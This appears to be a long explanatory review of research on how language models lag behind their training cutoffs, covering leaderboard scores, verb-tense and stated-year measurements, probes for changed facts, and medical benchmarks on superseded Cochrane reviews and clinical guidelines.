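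xAI's Grok 4 scored steadily at about 1.7 on events until late 2024, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, from an average of 1.25 on events up to February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later events. Its stated cutoff is January 2025. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021, two years before the drop, so a model's own statement is a poor guide to its cutoff.

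Pęzik and colleagues found that a dozen models from nine developers had their first drop in February 2023. They suggest that an early drop may mark the end of a first round of pretraining, followed by training on a smaller amount of newer text. That may be true of some models, but it seems unlikely that nine developers ended a training stage in the same month. The questions about later events may have been harder, or the developers may have relied on web data with the same gap.

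The scores also depend on how often a model guesses. Models were instructed to write "I don't know" when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that answer to 29% of the questions about the period before February 2023 and 47% of those about the following period, so some of the first drop in its score may reflect caution. Guessing can raise a score, because a model with no knowledge of a tennis semi-final still has an even chance of naming the winner.

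### Evidence from newer models

Pęzik and colleagues have since added newer models to a public leaderboard. These are the average scores, out of 2, for five of them:

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | July 2024 | December 2023 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
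| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | January 2025 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | August 2025 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

Within-cutoff lag has shrunk for this kind of question, at least in the strongest models. Llama 3.1's score for 2023 was less than half its score for 2022, although its stated cutoff covers all of 2023. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost as well on the events of 2024 as on those of 2021. The improvement is not universal. The score of Mistral's large model from December 2025 fell from 1.22 for 2022 to 0.98 for 2023 and 0.58 for 2024, although Mistral does not state its cutoff.

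Models still score poorly on the last months before their cutoff. GPT-5's score fell from 1.46 for June 2024 to 0.91 for July and 0.51 for September, the month of its stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.50 for December 2024, 0.21 for March 2025 and zero for June, although its training data run to August. Its successor, Opus 4.6, which has the same stated end date, is the model that needed a reminder about the January 2025 presidential inauguration. If an institution changed in the last six months before a model's cutoff, an outdated answer may well reflect thin coverage rather than a preference for older text.

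As of August 2026, the leaderboard had no models from that year. Its questions also don't test whether a model chooses a new answer over an old one. One sample question is about the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in December 2024. A model could answer it correctly and still name Thompson when asked who runs the company.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, published in August 2026, includes a test closer to that situation. The test asked models about the most recent instance of recurring events, such as which city last hosted the Winter Olympics, and used each answer to infer a current year. A model that names PyeongChang is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The answers did not point clearly to one current year, and verb tenses were a more reliable guide. The paper covers only open models with at most 27 billion weights,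 so its results may not apply to the leading chatbots. None of these studies has repeated the Llama 2 test on a leading model from 2026, and it remains unknown how much the preference for older answers has weakened in such models.

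## What measurements inside the model show about time

Besides reading a model's answers, researchers who have its weights can measure the probability of every possible next word and record each layer's activity, the list of numbers the layer computes on the way to a prediction. These measurements can give several different dates for the same small open model.

### The year implied by verb tense

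People write "In 1960 there was" about the past and "In 2040 there will be" about the future. A model must learn this pattern to predict text well, and the year at which it switches tense suggests which year it treats as the present. Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured this switch in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. For each year from 1950 to 2050, they gave a model the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The tense year is the first year for which the present and future verbs are more probable than the past ones.

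Across 13 pretrained models, the tense year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method missed it by 2.71 years. Four of the models show how the results vary:

| Model | End of training data | Tense year | Best-fitting Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion weights | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama, 7 billion | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
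| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the newer models. For the five models whose data end in 2020, both methods were within about half a year of the cutoff on average. For the eight whose data end in 2023, the tense year was off by 1.1 years and the Wikipedia date by 4.1. The tense year also tended to be slightly early, falling before the cutoff year in eight of the 13 models and after it in only one.

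Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a version with months. It reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but it dated OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model to January 2029, five years too late.

### Why tense and page versions give different dates

The perplexity method estimates the date of the Wikipedia text that a model predicts best, and searches of the training data found many old copies of Wikipedia's articles. That date can be correct even if it differs from the last date in the training data, so the 2.71 years are an error only if the goal is to find the last date.

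A model's verb tense probably follows the latest text in its training data because older text contains so little about later years. Suppose a collection has 900 pages written before 2022 and 100 written after it. Perhaps 10 of the old pages mention 2022 as a future year, while 50 of the new ones mention it as a past year. "In 2022 there was" then outnumbers "In 2022 there will be" by five to one, even though most of the pages are old. A company's encyclopedia entry is different because both old and new pages can contain a copy of it. Each copy makes its own version more familiar to the model, so the 900 old pages have the advantage. The same applies to the name of the company's chief executive, since pages from every period name somebody. A model can therefore use the right tense for a recent year and still give outdated facts.

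Counts from the training text support part of this explanation. Van Adrichem and colleagues took a sample from each of OLMo 2's two pretraining stages and counted which verbs followed "In [year] there". The counts alone implied a present of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The models' tense year also moved later between stages, from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-weight version and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-weight one. The most common year in the phrase "In [year]" was much earlier, 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, so the tense year does not simply reflect the year that the text mentions most. The researchers did not date the documents, so the link to the newest text remains an inference.

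They also found where the 7-billion-weight model stores the distinction. They ran it on pairs of prompts with different years, such as one past and one future, and looked for a single number, a weighted sum of one layer's activity, that would switch the tense when copied from one run into the other. They found such a number in layers 4 to 22, at the position of the year's last digits. Copying a randomly chosen sum had no systematic effect.

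### The year a model states

Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models directly for the current year, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. During pretraining, OLMo 2's answers were vague and too early. After the second stage, the larger version averaged 2016. The smaller one averaged 2011, and its answers varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt.

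Both versions began to state 2023 consistently during the first step of post-training, which is fine-tuning on sample requests and answers. To find out why, the researchers repeated this step on the smaller model with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently stated 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it stated 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. Training to follow instructions thus made the stated year consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determined which year it was.

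Chatbot developers often put the date in a model's standing instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on a version of the small model that they had fine-tuned with such an instruction. They set the current year in the instruction to each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the instruction in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the tense year matched it in only 1.7%.

The second figure, 1.7%, understates how well the model did on realistic dates. The tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the instruction, so it could match only 12 of the 351 target years. It matched six of those 12, which is 1.7% of all the target years. The model could not write as if it were 1900, but few users need that. A chatbot two years past its cutoff needs a much smaller shift, and the evidence on shifts of that size is mixed.

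Results for nine newer models were just as uneven. With the date in their instructions, the 27-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Qwen 3.5 always stated the right year. The tense year matched it in 53.3% of cases for the larger version and 1.1% for the smaller. In OLMo 2, changing selected weights could shift either the stated year or the tense year, but no single edit shifted both.

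### Recurring events and named events

The same study's test of recurring events, such as the Olympics, covered 18 facts, including the latest Nobel laureates, the US president and the most recent host of the football World Cup. The researchers asked both sizes of OLMo 2 each question in three wordings, before and after post-training. They marked an answer as current if it had been correct on any day of 2023, so a Nobel laureate from 2022 also counted.

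Even by a lenient standard, the pretrained models gave a current answer only 4% of the time. They gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and an invented one 15%. After fine-tuning on instructions, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions, and the share of current answers rose to 25%.

The tense years of these pretrained models were 2023 and 2024, so their grammar was up to date, but most of their answers were not. Many of the newer answers had become true well before the training cutoff. Joe Biden had taken office and Tokyo had hosted the Summer Olympics more than two years earlier. This is strong evidence of within-cutoff lag, at least in two small models. The wording of the questions may have made the lag worse. A phrase such as "the most recent Summer Olympics" appears in articles from 2009, 2013 and 2017, each time followed by a different city that was correct at the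 time.

The models' choice of tense also seems to depend on the year being written in digits. In another test, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". Those Games take place in 2028, yet the models favoured the past tense. They did so for events from every year tested, perhaps because most sentences that begin this way are about the past.

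### Answers sorted by when the fact changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked inside language models for signs that a particular fact had changed. They wrote 3,511 questions covering 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Each question specified a year between 2010 and 2026. They put the questions to six post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

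They compared each answer with a dated list of everyone who had held the post, and distinguished five main types. The last column adds up their counts for the six models:

| Type of answer | What the model named | Did the correct answer date from after the cutoff? | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | The right holder | No | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | A wrong holder, who had left before the cutoff | No | 1,903 |
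| Stale recall | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Yes | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Yes | 396 |
| Confabulation | A name that is not on the list | Yes | 2,139 |

An obsolete-current answer is wrong only because the facts changed after the model's training cutoff, whereas an anachronism is an error about a period that the training text covers. For example, when asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered Toshiba instead of Sharp, although its training text ran to 2022.

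Stale recall combines both problems. The correct answer dates from after the cutoff, and the name the model gave was already out of date at the cutoff. This happened in 454 (53%) of the 850 cases in which a post had changed hands after the cutoff and a model named a former holder. The cutoff alone does not explain these answers, because a model with perfect recall of its training period would have named the last holder before the cutoff.

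The number of anachronisms is a less reliable measure of lag. An answer counts as an anachronism whenever the person named had left before the cutoff, so the count also includes errors in the opposite direction, such as naming a team's 2018 coach when asked about 2012. Outdated names were also far from the most common error. These small models often did not know the answer for any period, and about 59% of all answers fell into another group, mostly unrecognised names for facts that had not changed since the cutoff.

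### Detecting changed facts with a probe

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each model. A probe of this kind takes the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on from one layer's activity, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training sets each probe's weights w and constant b so that changed facts score high and unchanged facts score low. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the first word of its answer. They trained the probes on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest.

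The probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 across the six models, with an average of 0.89. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

The year in a question could serve as a shortcut for predicting whether a fact has changed since the cutoff, because only questions about later dates can involve such a change. To limit this, Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after the cutoff. Without that restriction, the average was 0.96. Some of the shortcut probably remains, because for a model with a 2022 cutoff, a question about 2026 is still more likely to involve a change than one about 2024.

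Existing methods of spotting unreliable answers scored close to chance, with averages of 0.49 to 0.57. Most measure uncertainty, for example by checking how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words or whether it gives the same answer several times, but outdated answers tend to be consistent. By one measure, the model was more confident in 31% of its outdated answers than in its median correct answer.

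Uncertainty can still help find outdated answers. On the same measure, it averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated names and 2.93 for invented names. But the models also gave many wrong, high-uncertainty answers about facts that had not changed, which is probably why uncertainty failed to distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones.

Elbadry and colleagues go further and argue that no method based on correctness or uncertainty could work, because a model represents change along an independent direction. As evidence, they report that the probe weights for change are almost perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so this is weak evidence by itself. Removing ten directions associated with uncertainty changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.007, which is stronger evidence.

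A simpler comparison did find an overlap with uncertainty. They took the average activity for changed facts and subtracted the average for unchanged ones. In Llama 2, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.60 with the equivalent direction for uncertainty, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. They attribute such overlaps to confounding factors, like how unfamiliar a name is. The directions that the probes learned may therefore be independent of uncertainty even if some of the other activity that accompanies a change is not.

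### How a model could register a change it never saw

A model whose training text ended in 2022 contains no record of a dismissal in 2023. If a probe can still identify the affected post, it must be using something correlated with such changes.

A probe may be detecting how often posts of that kind change hands. Football coaches seldom stay as long as a company's owners do, and a model can learn this from old text. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) used the same idea explicitly, training systems to predict how long a fact would stay true, such as four years for the host of the last Summer Olympics. If more time than that had passed since a model's training, the method lowered the confidence in the model's answer. Elbadry and colleagues mixed four kinds of post in one dataset, so a probe could gain some accuracy just by recognising football coaches.

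The probe may instead detect thin or recent evidence. A post that changes hands every year leaves little text about each holder, and there may be very little about the latest one. Models do seem to retain some record of when they learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that probes could distinguish entities a model had learned about early in training from those it had learned about late, with about 90% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain this. An earlier version, *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reports a similar effect after fine-tuning on three or six datasets in sequence. But the order of training matches the order in which texts were written only if developers put newer text towards the end.

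A comparison by Elbadry and colleagues bears on this explanation. They asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. In 12 pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher 97.5 to 99.8% of the time. The pair with the closest cutoffs was Mistral (September 2023) and Llama 3.1 (December 2023). Llama 3.1 could have seen only a few weeks of text about these changes. If such limited, recent evidence were enough to produce a high score, the two models should have scored about the same, but Mistral scored higher on 99.2% of the 128 questions.

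The result counts against the simplest form of the thin-evidence explanation, but the difference between the models may come partly from their probes. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using labels based on that model's cutoff. The Mistral probe therefore learned to give high scores to changes from late 2023, while the Llama 3.1 probe learned to give them low ones.

The comparison also seems to include facts the probes were trained on. It used 985 questions for Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, but a fifth of the dataset is only about 700. A probe can score well on facts from its training by memorising them.

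A cleaner test would use pairs of coaches appointed by similar clubs in the same month before the cutoff, where one was dismissed after the cutoff and the other is still in the post. A probe that relies on the type of post or the amount of recent text should do no better than chance on these pairs. If a probe did better, the model would have to contain some information about each coach's prospects, such as reports of poor results. That is possible, but it would be a forecast of the dismissal rather than knowledge of it.

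### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information inside a model that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. *When and How Long?* (2026) gives an example from calculations with calendar dates. A probe recovered the day of the year from a layer's activity, but removing the direction the probe used did not affect the model's answers. Removing a different set of directions from the same layer left the model unable to do the task.

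Elbadry and colleagues found something similar. When they removed a direction associated with outdated answers and asked Llama 2 the same 300 questions again, none of its answers changed. In Mistral and Llama 3.1, fewer than 10% did. Strengthening the direction had more effect. In all five models tested this way, it lowered the score of the outdated name, while the score of the current holder rose, usually by a small amount, or stayed about the same. The study reports these changes in scores rather than corrected answers.

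The same intervention also lowered the scores of correct names in three of the five models and raised those of former holders. Elbadry and colleagues therefore conclude that the direction reflects competition between several possible holders rather than outdatedness itself. This fits the idea that the probe partly detects posts with high turnover, which have more possible holders.

Even so, software could run the probe on each question and search for newer documents only when the score is high, which would avoid unnecessary searches. Elbadry and colleagues say that this achieves comparable accuracy with fewer resources, but they give no figures. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a model's developer can use it but someone using a commercial chatbot through a website cannot. It also needs a separate set of labelled examples for each model, and a high score does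 not show what the new answer is.

Reputations would be even harder to probe, because they have no recorded date of change to train a probe on. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that gradual or disputed changes would need a different kind of test.

### Components that respond to a year

Two studies looked at how the year in a question affects which name a model gives. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song examined three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They replaced parts of each layer with a transcoder, a larger but more readable substitute that splits the activity into thousands of features. In the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, they found 31 features that were active for every year they tested, and about 40 for each individual year. Some features responded to topics associated with a period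 rather than to the digits of the year, including one for the coronavirus pandemic.

Suppressing the 31 general features lowered the match between the model's answers to questions about 2020 and its usual answers for that year from 0.91 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. The model gave fewer answers tied to the requested year, but its answers did not become more current. It often gave a name that fitted neither that year nor the present.

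Amplifying the features for one year was less effective. When a question did not mention a year, amplifying the 2020 features raised the match with the 2020 answer from 0.07 to 0.18. Putting the year in the question raised it to 0.35. Amplifying the 2024 features made hardly any difference. Govindan and colleagues suggest that they applied the change too broadly, and that the model's attention components, which move information between words, may also need adjusting.

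Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give the more detailed account in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct completion is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They found that the year influences the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, it changes the model's representation of the person, so that "Cristiano Ronaldo" represents the player as he was in 2010. From the middle layers onward, the representation of the prompt's last word also takes in information directly from the year, and later layers convert this into a preference for one team.

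To test the route through the person's name, Niwa and colleagues ran the same prompt with two different years and copied the internal state at the name from one run into the other. This raised the score of the copied year's answer, lowered the score of the original year's answer, and barely changed the scores for other years. To test the direct route, they copied only the information that the last word draws from the year, which closed 37 to 49% of the gap between the two answers. The effects of the two routes were roughly additive, and most questions involved both. The route through the name mattered more for questions about who held a political or similar office, while the direct route mattered more for questions about sports teams.

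Some parts of the model that responded to the year affected the answer much less than parts that responded to the kind of question, such as which team or which office. When Niwa and colleagues blocked what the most time-sensitive attention components read from the name, the top answer changed in 2 to 5% of prompts. Blocking the components that responded to the kind of question changed it in 52 to 67%.

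These experiments help explain why adding a date to a question so often brings out a newer name, as Hossain and colleagues found. The date gives the model a way to choose among the names it has learned. But Niwa and colleagues included only facts that a model already answered correctly for at least two different years, and every prompt stated the year, so they did not test how a model chooses when the question has no date. It could in principle fall back on its own idea of the present, but in OLMo 2 the stated year and the tense year had different internal mechanisms, and neither kept the model from naming an earlier Olympic host.

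## Medical questions on which the evidence changed

Changes in medical opinion are unusually well documented. A systematic review collects the research on a question, assesses its quality and gives a dated conclusion. Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in these reviews, updates many of them as new trials appear, and some updates overturn the earlier conclusion. In 2014, for example, a Cochrane review found that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies and strongly supported giving them. The 2023 version rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for larger trials.

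Because both conclusions are on record, researchers can check whether a model's answer matches the old one or the new one. These conclusions are also more like reputations than a chief executive's name is, because reviewers must weigh conflicting evidence to decide whether a treatment works.

### Questions from 16,501 reviews

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 of the 16,501 results and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

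Most of the reviews had no update, but 4,379 were successive versions covering 1,535 questions. The verdict had changed for 512 of those questions, and the annotators checked all the verdicts in this smaller set by hand. Most of the latest verdicts date from before 2023, the year Vladika and colleagues give for the models' cutoffs, so the set mainly tests for within-cutoff lag.

Eight models answered the questions without any supporting documents. On the 512 questions whose verdict had changed, between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of a model's answers matched the outdated verdict. Each model also received two F1 scores, one against the old verdicts and one against the latest. F1 combines the share of cases of each verdict that a model found with how often it was right when it gave that verdict, averaged over the three verdicts.

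Six models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the latest ones, by up to 4.8 points for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.2 for Mistral. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 scored higher against the latest verdicts. Llama 3.3's margin was 7.4 points. The paper gives OLMo 2's margin as 2.9 points, but the scores it reports, 33.2 and 29.3, differ by 3.9.

### How far the results exceed guessing

Vladika and colleagues conclude that the test shows "consistent reliance on outdated knowledge across all models". But a model picking one of three verdicts at random would match the outdated one 33.3% of the time. The highest result is about 7 points above that random rate, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 are slightly below the random rate.

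A preference for one verdict could also produce much of the pattern, because the old and new verdicts are distributed differently:

| Verdict | Outdated verdicts | Latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 (29.7%) | 221 (43.2%) |
| Refuted | 123 (24.0%) | 131 (25.6%) |
| Not enough information | 237 (46.3%) | 160 (31.3%) |

A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46.3% of the outdated verdicts, more than any of the eight real models did, without remembering any reviews. One that always answered "supported" would match 43.2% of the latest verdicts and seem up to date. The F1 scores have the same weakness. The first model would score 5.2 points higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, and the second would score 4.8 points higher against the new ones. Of the eight real models, only Llama 3.3 has a gap outside this range, scoring more than 4.8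 points higher against the new verdicts.

Average recall, which the paper also reports, is a fairer measure:

average recall = (supported cases found + refuted cases found + not-enough-information cases found) / 3

Each term is the percentage of cases with that verdict that the model answered correctly. The model that always answers "not enough information" gets (0 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 33.3%. Any other model whose answers don't depend on the question gets the same score, whichever verdict it gives most often, because its three percentages always add up to 100.

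| Model | Answers matching the outdated verdict | Average recall, outdated verdicts | Average recall, latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
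| PMC-LLaMA, 13 billion | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral, 7 billion | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |

On this measure, six models still fit the old verdicts better, by 1.7 to 6.3 points, so a preference for one verdict doesn't fully explain the difference. But chance alone can move one of these averages by about 2 points in a set of 512 questions, and even the best result is only 6.5 points above guessing. The test suggests that most of these models lean slightly towards the older verdicts, but that they had learned little about either the old verdicts or the new ones. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, which had extra training on biomedical papers, did no better than the rest.

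Individual answers are sometimes more convincing than the totals. Mistral's answer about probiotics for premature babies was that they reduce the risk, and it cited the 2014 Cochrane review. Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. An early review found little evidence on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria, and the 2019 update found the practice beneficial. Llama 3.3's answer was that research did not recommend it. The paper presents this answer as outdated, but it matches neither review.

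### Older reviews in the training data

To find a cause, Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, an open collection that they identify as OLMo 2's training data. The name of Cochrane's journal appeared 144,493 times. When they searched for each review's title, the titles of older reviews generally appeared more often than those of recent ones. This fits the argument that older text has had more time to spread.

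The link to the models' answers is weak, though. Updated Cochrane reviews often keep their original title, so counting titles can't distinguish the old conclusion from the new one. And OLMo 2, the only model with searchable training data, gave the smallest share of outdated answers.

The full set of 16,501 questions shows a clearer trend. Averaged over five models, F1 scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. A 2023 cutoff can't explain a drop that begins in 2017. Thinner coverage of newer research could explain it, but the mix of verdicts and the difficulty of the questions may also have changed over the years.

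### Current and superseded guidelines

Clinical guidelines, the treatment recommendations that professional societies publish, provide another dated record. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, traced 3,411 series of guidelines through their successive versions. They used language models to extract recommendations that had changed and to write 721 multiple-choice questions, a test they call TempoMed-Bench. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". These are the results for five of the 14 models:

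| Model | Current | Superseded | Either wrong alternative | "I don't know" or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

Outdated advice is easier to detect in this test than in the Cochrane test. GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation five times as often as the two other wrong answers combined, while a model guessing at random would choose it half as often as those two. Most of GPT-5's wrong answers were therefore advice that had once been correct, though real former advice may also look more plausible than an invented alternative. Still, all 14 models chose the current recommendation at least about twice as often as the superseded one.

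As with the Cochrane questions, accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, and it declined gradually with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because newer guidelines had thinner coverage. Thinner coverage cannot explain correct answers about guidelines issued after the cutoff. Some of those answers may be guesses, and others may draw on trials published years before a society changed its advice.

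Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, so that the superseded recommendation became the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. In one run, GPT-5 gave the correct answer for 79.7% of the current guidelines and 37.7% of the superseded ones.

Models did much worse on the superseded guidelines, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they gave the older version because more text repeated it. The gradual decline is evidence that models learn recent material less well, but it doesn't show that they give old advice instead of new when they have learned both. A model can be more accurate on long-established guidelines in general and still give the newer version of any particular one. For instance, it might answer better about a 2012 asthma guideline that is still in force than about a 2023 obesity guideline,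 yet give the 2023 obesity advice rather than the 2018 version.

Several things could explain the newer version's advantage. Later articles often explain that a recommendation has been replaced, so even text about the old advice can support the new. Post-training may also reward current advice. The test's design could contribute too, because the language model that wrote the options treated the current recommendation as the correct answer. If its wording made that option more attractive, scores would be higher on current guidelines and lower on superseded ones.

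In a smaller test that did not use multiple choice, Guan and colleagues asked five models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation under the guidelines in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. The percentages they report correspond to 55 pairs of recommendations. For seven pairs, GPT-5 accepted only the new version in every year, and for none did it accept only the old version in every year. GPT-4.1 accepted only the new version throughout for 12 pairs and only the old version for three. The other three models also favoured the new version, although Qwen 2.5 did so by only eight pairs to seven. Models rarely switched to the new version at the right date. GPT-5 did so for two pairs and GPT-4.1 for one. Most of GPT-5's answers followed no consistent pattern over time.

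### Recent reversals and newer models

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on 87 medical recommendations that official bodies had reversed. All 12 were right almost every time on reversals that predated their training by years. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between old and recent reversals was statistically significant for ten of the models.

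The old advice in the long-settled cases had also filled textbooks and articles before it was withdrawn, yet the models gave the new answer, so an early lead in the amount of text evidently does not last forever. The errors in the recent cases are harder to explain, because some of the changes came after the models' cutoffs. The recent cases also involve different questions, which may be harder.

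The best models of late 2026 know much more about current rules. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian prescribing, billing, vaccination and other clinical rules, many of which change every year. Unaided accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. When Epstein repeated the questions with the relevant rule supplied, 86% of the failures disappeared. As Epstein points out, these failures do not show whether a model had learned an older rule or none. On a few of the questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, wrong answers gave an older rule, the rule for the general population or another country's rule.

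Outdated answer keys affect medical tests too. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on lung cancer questions with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. On an older test whose lung cancer answers were largely out of date, its accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.2%.

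### Advice that was never current

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, took 195 current recommendations on diabetes and HIV care and wrote an incompatible version of each. For example, they changed an age limit or a diagnostic threshold, or replaced one treatment with another. A language model then placed both versions of each recommendation in 11 patient scenarios, ten of which included a complicating factor such as the patient's own diagnosis or a lack of money. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in the resulting 4,290 scenarios.

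Qwen 2.5 72B endorsed 92% of the current advice but rejected only 28% of the altered advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% and rejected 40%, and its average of the two rates, 65%, was the highest of any model tested. A model that endorsed everything would average 50%. Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the altered advice, but its average was no higher than 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

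These errors are poor evidence of outdated knowledge. Wu and colleagues invented the "outdated" versions, so the models could not have learned them from old guidelines, except where an alteration happened to match real former advice. The results mostly show how readily each model agrees with a plausible recommendation. Wu and colleagues called the test DriftMedQA in the preprint and renamed it ConflictMedQA in the published version. The published abstract describes the altered advice as "incorrect", which is more accurate than "outdated".

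### Supplying the guideline or training on it

Wu and colleagues also compared two remedies. For retrieval, they added the two most similar of the 195 current recommendations to each scenario, and the right one was among them 92% of the time. For preference training, they showed a model pairs of responses and adjusted its weights until it favoured the response that endorsed the current advice in all 195 pairs. They tried preference training, alone and with retrieval, only on three small models.

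One of their measures was the contradiction rate. Among the pairs where a model endorsed at least one version, this is the share where it endorsed both:

| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Preference training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.40 | below 0.34 | 0.10 |

Retrieval made all the tested models more likely to endorse current advice, but it made two of them worse at rejecting altered advice. This may be because the altered version closely resembles the retrieved text, so a small model treats the text as support and overlooks the changed number or condition. Preference training alone barely helped Llama 3, even though the model had memorised every correct recommendation. Combining retrieval with preference training gave all three models their lowest contradiction rate and best overall accuracy.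 But the scenarios came from the same 195 pairs that Wu and colleagues used for training and retrieval. The gains therefore show that models can learn to apply specific advice to new patients, but are weak evidence of how they would handle the next guideline change.

Supplying a guideline can be very effective when it was not in the model's training data. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 on five hepatitis B cases a few days after the World Health Organization changed its advice in 2024. Agreement with the new guideline was 51% without the text and 91% with it.

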